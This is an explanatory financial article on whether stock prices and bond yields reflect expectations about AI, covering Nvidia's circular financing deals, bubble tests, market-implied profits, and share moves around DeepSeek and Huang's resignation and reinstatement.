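*Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covers a Goldman analysis of two mistakes that lead investors to overpay. One is the fallacy of aggregation, valuing each company as a winner without checking whether all of them can win together. Chip designers, AI developers and cloud companies partly compete for the same money, and one company's revenue is often another's cost. By July 2026, AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value, far more than Goldman's baseline estimate of what AI would earn for US companies.

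The fallacy of extrapolation is to assume that early profits will keep growing, even though competition usually erodes them. If Nvidia's gross margin in the October 2026 quarter had been 56.9%, as in fiscal 2023, instead of 74.8%, its operating profit on the same sales would have been more than a quarter lower.

Wilson and Chang did not predict a crash, and they wrote that it was less obvious than in 1999 that the market was pricing in more than the economy could deliver.

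### Circular financing

Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips comes from companies that Nvidia helps to fund. Suppose it pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. The developer uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back, less about $2.5 billion for making the chips. Its accounts show $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. The investment does not count as an expense because Nvidia still owns the shares.

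The sale can raise Nvidia's market value by much more than the sale amount. If about $6 billion of that profit is left after tax and investors expect it every year, it adds around $100 billion to Nvidia's market value at 17 times profit. The first sale is weak evidence of demand because Nvidia supplied the money, though the chips are real and the developer may well earn enough to keep buying them.

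Nvidia's best-known deal of this kind began in September 2025 with a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of data centers running on Nvidia's systems. Huang had estimated that each gigawatt brought Nvidia about $35 billion in sales, so an investment of $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered less than a third of OpenAI's purchases.

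Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was not a binding contract. By February 2026 Huang was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead, as Tech Times reported in *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center, according to reports in July. By mid-August the figure was below $120 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026). The guarantee would cost Nvidia money only if OpenAI failed to pay its rent.

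Nvidia already owned shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, when it agreed in September 2025 to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The agreement, initially valued at $6.3 billion, runs until April 2032. In January 2026 Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The purchase guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, and CoreWeave spends much of the borrowed money on Nvidia's chips.

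Telecom equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s by lending customers the money to buy their equipment, known as vendor financing. By 2000 Lucent, one of the largest, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One of those customers, a young telephone company called Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent lost money on its loans just as its sales were collapsing, because the customers that couldn't repay had also stopped buying.

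Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. It had put $4.7 billion into other companies over nine months, about 3% of its revenue for the period, and said that these companies raised most of their money elsewhere. Hyperscale customers, which can pay for chips out of their own cash flow and borrowing, provided 56% of data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter. But some of them buy chips partly to rent to OpenAI, so their orders aren't fully independent of it.

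The 3% figure is out of date. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI equals about 7% of the revenue it expects this fiscal year, and a guarantee of $120 billion would equal 28%, slightly more than Lucent's share. Nvidia could bear a loss far more easily than Lucent could. It earned $226 billion over its last four reported quarters, nearly twice the guarantee, whereas Lucent's promises were several times its annual profit. The larger danger is that Nvidia would probably have to pay on the guarantee at the same time as it lost orders, as happened to Lucent.

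### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

Goldman's own analysts were concerned about how the boom was being financed. In Wealth Professional's *Goldman Sachs says AI not yet in a bubble*, Eric Sheridan pointed to AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure providers that were buying from and investing in one another. Kash Rangan was more worried about companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which were selling bonds to pay for data centers.

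A year later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, also warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

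Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that do not appear among a company's debts. For example, a separate company may borrow money to build a data center while a hyperscaler promises to lease the building or to cover any shortfall. Investors who look only at the hyperscaler's reported debt will underestimate what it could owe. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

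The Bank is responsible for the stability of the financial system, and its warning is mostly about how losses could spread. For example, investors who lose money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay their loans. So far that has hardly happened. When the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, the Bank found limited effects on other markets.

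### What statistical bubble tests can detect

Some researchers look for bubbles in share prices alone. The usual test estimates how today's price depends on yesterday's:

price today = δ × price yesterday + a random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up or return to an earlier level. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, meaning its gains tend to get larger as it rises. The test starts with an early stretch of data and repeats the estimate as each new day is added. By this definition, a bubble begins when the evidence for explosive growth crosses a threshold and ends when that evidence fades.

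Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted the test for shares whose volatility changes over time, because older versions can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. Among twelve large technology and chip companies, the older method found bubbles in eleven for 2022 to 2026, while theirs found bubbles in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The episodes at Alphabet, Micron and TSMC began in autumn 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in 2026. The test found a bubble in the Nasdaq index from 1995 to 2000 but none from 2020 to 2026.

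The evidence for individual stocks is weaker than it seems. A stock with no bubble would cross the threshold about 10% of the time, so one false alarm among twelve would be unsurprising. Over the full period, only Micron's estimate of δ was clearly above 1. The method also allows for only one bubble per stock, so it would miss a second one at Nvidia.

Such a test can detect accelerating prices, but it can't show whether profits justify them. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble to January to August 2024 in one place and to November 2023 to September 2024 in another. Nvidia's profit was also growing rapidly at the time, having risen nearly sevenfold in fiscal 2024. Even after the drop in autumn 2026, the company was worth more than when its supposed bubble ended.

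Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review several methods and conclude that no single one can settle the question. They propose a framework that combines price tests with estimates of what companies are worth, measures of hype, and checks on whether investment pays for itself, but they make no new estimates. They judge AI to be a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centers, and less in the leading chip companies, which have large revenues and high margins.

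People who think the market is overpriced don't consider chip companies safe, because customers may order more than they need during a shortage and then cut back. They also cite a 2019 study by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, which found that industries whose share prices had risen sharply were more likely to crash afterwards, though their average returns were not necessarily low.

Wang and Chen's check on investment is the most useful part of the framework because it does not depend on share prices. Each year, AI revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus the return that investors require on the money invested. A $100 billion data center that costs $10 billion a year to run, with investors who require a 10% return, needs $40 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts five years, and about $53 billion if it lasts three.

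## What the prices say about the future of AI

Share prices combine the judgments of many people who lose money when they are wrong. An investor who learns that a cloud company is about to cut its chip orders can profit by selling Nvidia's shares, and the selling lowers the price before the cut becomes public. Public predictions about AI range from abundance to extinction, but people risk little money by making them. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore look to markets for what people with "skin in the game" believe about AI.

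Nvidia's share price contains more information about the near future than the distant future, because fewer people bet on distant events. Someone who expects Nvidia's profits to collapse next year can bet against the shares and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who expects the collapse in ten years could be right and still lose money for nine.

### From a market value to a required profit

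A market-implied forecast is the future profit that would have to occur for today's price to be fair. The simplest way to calculate one assumes that a company pays its owners cash every year, starting a year from now, and that the payment grows at a constant rate forever:

value = yearly cash flow / (required return − growth)

Shareholders who require a return of 8% a year and expect cash to grow 3% a year will pay $20 for each dollar of next year's cash, because 1 / (0.08 − 0.03) = 20. AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value between November 2022 and July 2026. On these assumptions, that gain requires about $1.35 trillion of additional cash a year, and a gain of $9 trillion would require $450 billion.

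| Required return | Growth | Cash needed for $27 trillion | Cash needed for $9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | $1.35 trillion | $450 billion |
| 8% | 5% | $0.81 trillion | $270 billion |
| 10% | 3% | $1.89 trillion | $630 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $1.35 trillion | $450 billion |
| 8%, payments start five years later | 3% | $1.98 trillion | $660 billion |

Only the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect matters to the price, so investors who require a high return can pay the same price as investors who accept a low one if they also expect faster growth.

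Whether Nvidia's market value implies lower or higher profit than it earns now depends on the return investors are assumed to require. Nvidia was worth $3.35 trillion on 4 December 2026 and had earned $226 billion over its last four reported quarters. If investors require a return of 8% a year and profit grows 3% a year, justifying that value takes a profit of $168 billion a year, a quarter less than Nvidia earned. If they require 11% because the shares are risky, it takes $268 billion, almost a fifth more than Nvidia earned.

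A price also reflects an average over possible futures. If investors saw a one-in-four chance of AI profits of $3 trillion a year and a three-in-four chance of $800 billion, they would pay for the average, $1.35 trillion, even though they thought profits would most likely fall well short of that "implied" figure.

### Goldman's comparison of market gains with AI profits

In July 2026 Wilson and Chang compared the $27 trillion gain with the additional income that AI could bring to US companies. According to Goldman Sachs, their baseline estimate of that income's present value was about $9 trillion.

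In the November 2025 version of Goldman's estimate, which Lichtenberg described, AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, and GDP and company earnings end up about 15% higher than they would without AI. Goldman discounts to today's value the part of the extra output that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. This gave a baseline of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The result depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, how much it raises productivity and how much of the gain goes to capital.

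Other Goldman economists, including Joseph Briggs, had used the same $8 trillion to argue that companies were not spending too much on AI, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Don't fear the AI bubble*. Both uses of the number are reasonable, because an $8 trillion payoff easily covers a few hundred billion dollars a year of investment but not the $19 trillion in market value that AI-related companies had already gained by November 2025.

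The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a 15% productivity gain would be worth roughly $4.5 trillion a year. The $450 billion a year that would justify a $9 trillion gain in market value is 10% of that, and the $1.35 trillion that would justify a $27 trillion gain is 30%. These percentages would have to be higher in practice because the productivity gain takes ten years to build up. Wilson and Chang likewise concluded that the most credible case for the higher value is one in which AI companies take an unusually large share of total profits.

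Some of the $27 trillion came from growth in the hyperscalers' other businesses rather than from AI. The 2025 estimate also counted only productivity gains in the United States, while Nvidia and its customers sell all over the world. These two factors explain only part of the gap, because by November 2025 chip companies and the large private AI developers had together gained more than the $8 trillion baseline, and most of their gains plausibly came from AI.

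The fall in the autumn of 2026 narrowed the gap less than one might expect. *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion from its peak before it began to recover. Part of that loss, though, only reversed gains made since July. If AI-related companies as a group ended up $4 trillion below their July value, their gain since 2022 would still be $23 trillion, above the top of Goldman's earlier range.

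Higher interest rates also reduce the baseline. If the required return rises from 8% to 9%, $450 billion a year growing at 3% is worth $7.5 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

### Why profit is a poor measure of AI progress

Suppose an AI system can do a job that used to cost $100, and running it costs $5. A company with no competitors might charge $80 and keep $75. If five companies offer equally good systems, competition could push the price close to $5, and nearly all of the benefit would go to customers. The same technology would support a high share price only in the first case.

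Some developers already create this kind of competition by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites two studies that found these models sell for 70 to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. Closed models still tend to be the most capable, so their owners can charge more as long as customers need the best.

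Governments can also reduce how much AI companies profit from progress by taxing them or restricting where they sell. And some of the profit may go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. The three largest private AI developers were worth almost $1 trillion in November 2025. Goldman included them in its total, but they weren't in the S&P 500.

A shortage of chips can also make Nvidia very profitable in a year when AI models improve slowly. Share prices carry almost no information about extreme outcomes, because investors have no reason to pay for profits that would arrive after human extinction or in a world so rich that money no longer matters.

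### What interest rates imply

Interest rates avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on which companies win. The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and in a simple economic model it has three parts:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (risk aversion × expected growth in consumption)

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or think they may not be alive, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. With a typical risk aversion of 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the real interest rate, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one.

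*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or disastrous, within 30 years, because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. According to the paper, either such AI was far away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive, but low rates alone can't show which.

Interest rates have risen since, but too many things affect them for their level to serve as a measure of AI expectations. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.1% on 12 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). That yield includes expected inflation, oil prices were climbing, and traders saw a 91% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December.

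In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news on bond yields. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured yields from several weeks before each release to several weeks after, then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

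Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, changes as large occurred around random dates only about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time using 30. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

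The results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about AI progress. In the simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if news of faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth.

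Several other explanations allow growth expectations to rise while yields fall:

- Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. The interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero even as growth jumps from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may enrich people who own shares while making the buyers of safe bonds expect to be poorer.
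- AI could make US government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would grow much faster than spending.

Björkegren's study of 47 models, about half of them open-weight, makes the pattern harder to interpret. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. Bond investors may care more about who will receive the gains from AI than about how fast it improves, although a few dozen overlapping events are weak evidence for any of these theories.

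Andrews and Farboodi also checked Nvidia's shares and found little systematic reaction to either group of releases. Nvidia's price swings so much for other reasons that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Still, if a major new model doesn't reliably move the shares, a rise in the shares is weak evidence that AI is advancing faster.

### The DeepSeek selloff

A few sharp one-day moves in Nvidia's share price give clues about what investors were reacting to. Comparing Nvidia with its rivals and customers helps, because news about AI demand should move all of their share prices, while news about Nvidia's management should not.

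On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. Shares in other chip and data-center companies fell too.

Pessimists concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. Optimists replied that cheaper AI would attract more use, as more efficient steam engines once increased demand for coal. If each task needs 90% less computing, chip sales still grow if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Skeptics pointed out that DeepSeek's cost figure left out its earlier research and the purchase of its chips, which came from Nvidia.

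Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, fell again in the spring during a selloff over tariffs, and reached a new record by late June. Its data-center revenue grew 68% in the fiscal year that began just as DeepSeek's model came out, so the forecast of weak demand was wrong, at least for that year.

The selloff reflected investors' expectations about spending on AI chips. As a measure of AI progress, the share price moved in the wrong direction, because a capable model at a much lower cost was good news about the technology. Investors also reacted late, since DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and published the training cost in December.

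### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's shares were already falling when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, during a board investigation. *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) reported a one-day drop of 9.26%. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) listed the investigation, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure among the causes.

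On the day of the resignation, Nvidia fell as much as 14% at the open but closed 4.3% lower, at $166.19. Its rivals AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5%, and the S&P 500 slipped 0.35%. Investors seem to have treated the resignation as news about Nvidia with little bearing on AI as a whole, and to have expected customers to keep buying AI chips but to buy more of them from other companies.

Nvidia reported very strong results on 17 November, but its shares continued to fall. Six days later the board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose 31.5%, their biggest one-day percentage gain since 2003, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). The rise added about $952 billion to Nvidia's market value, considerably more than the DeepSeek loss.

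Nothing about AI technology had changed that day. Part of the gain presumably reflected the value investors placed on Huang's leadership, and part probably came from lower legal and political risk, because President Trump had pressed for the reinstatement and said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. By 4 December about two thirds of the gain had disappeared.

But the rest of the market rose as well. The S&P 500 was up 4% early that morning, and Nvidia, at roughly 5% of the index, accounted for less than half of that. Investors may have feared that trouble at Nvidia would spread to the many AI companies it supplies and funds. Xinhua quoted James St. Aubin, an investment manager, as saying that Huang's return did not answer doubts about whether AI spending would pay off.

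These swings may also have broken the DeepSeek record for a one-day loss, about $590 billion. The 9.26% drop erased less than $460 billion, since it left Nvidia below its value at the end of 2025. The fall on 20 November may have been larger. A 31.5% gain worth $952 billion implies that Nvidia closed that day at about $3.0 trillion, or $125 a share. If the shares had closed at $150 or more the day before, the loss on 20 November matched or exceeded the record. The size of the full day's loss is uncertain, because the shares were down only 3.7% late that morning, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

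### Two reports on the same day

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December 2026, reducing its market value by about $280 billion. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes the fall to the reports about OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late filing.

Nvidia's delayed filing was its first missed quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr, and came three days after the chief financial officer told investors the report was well on its way. The delay concerned only Nvidia, so it doesn't explain why Oracle and CoreWeave fell. The OpenAI report does, since both depend heavily on OpenAI as a customer. Nvidia accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the S&P 500's 1.47% decline, but weak employment figures came out the same day, so not all of the remaining decline was about AI.

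We can't tell from the price how much of Nvidia's own fall came from each report. Even the part that came from the report about OpenAI is ambiguous, because a company can miss an ambitious target while its revenue grows quickly, or lose customers to a rival with a better model. In the second case, OpenAI's disappointing revenue would be a result of progress in AI.
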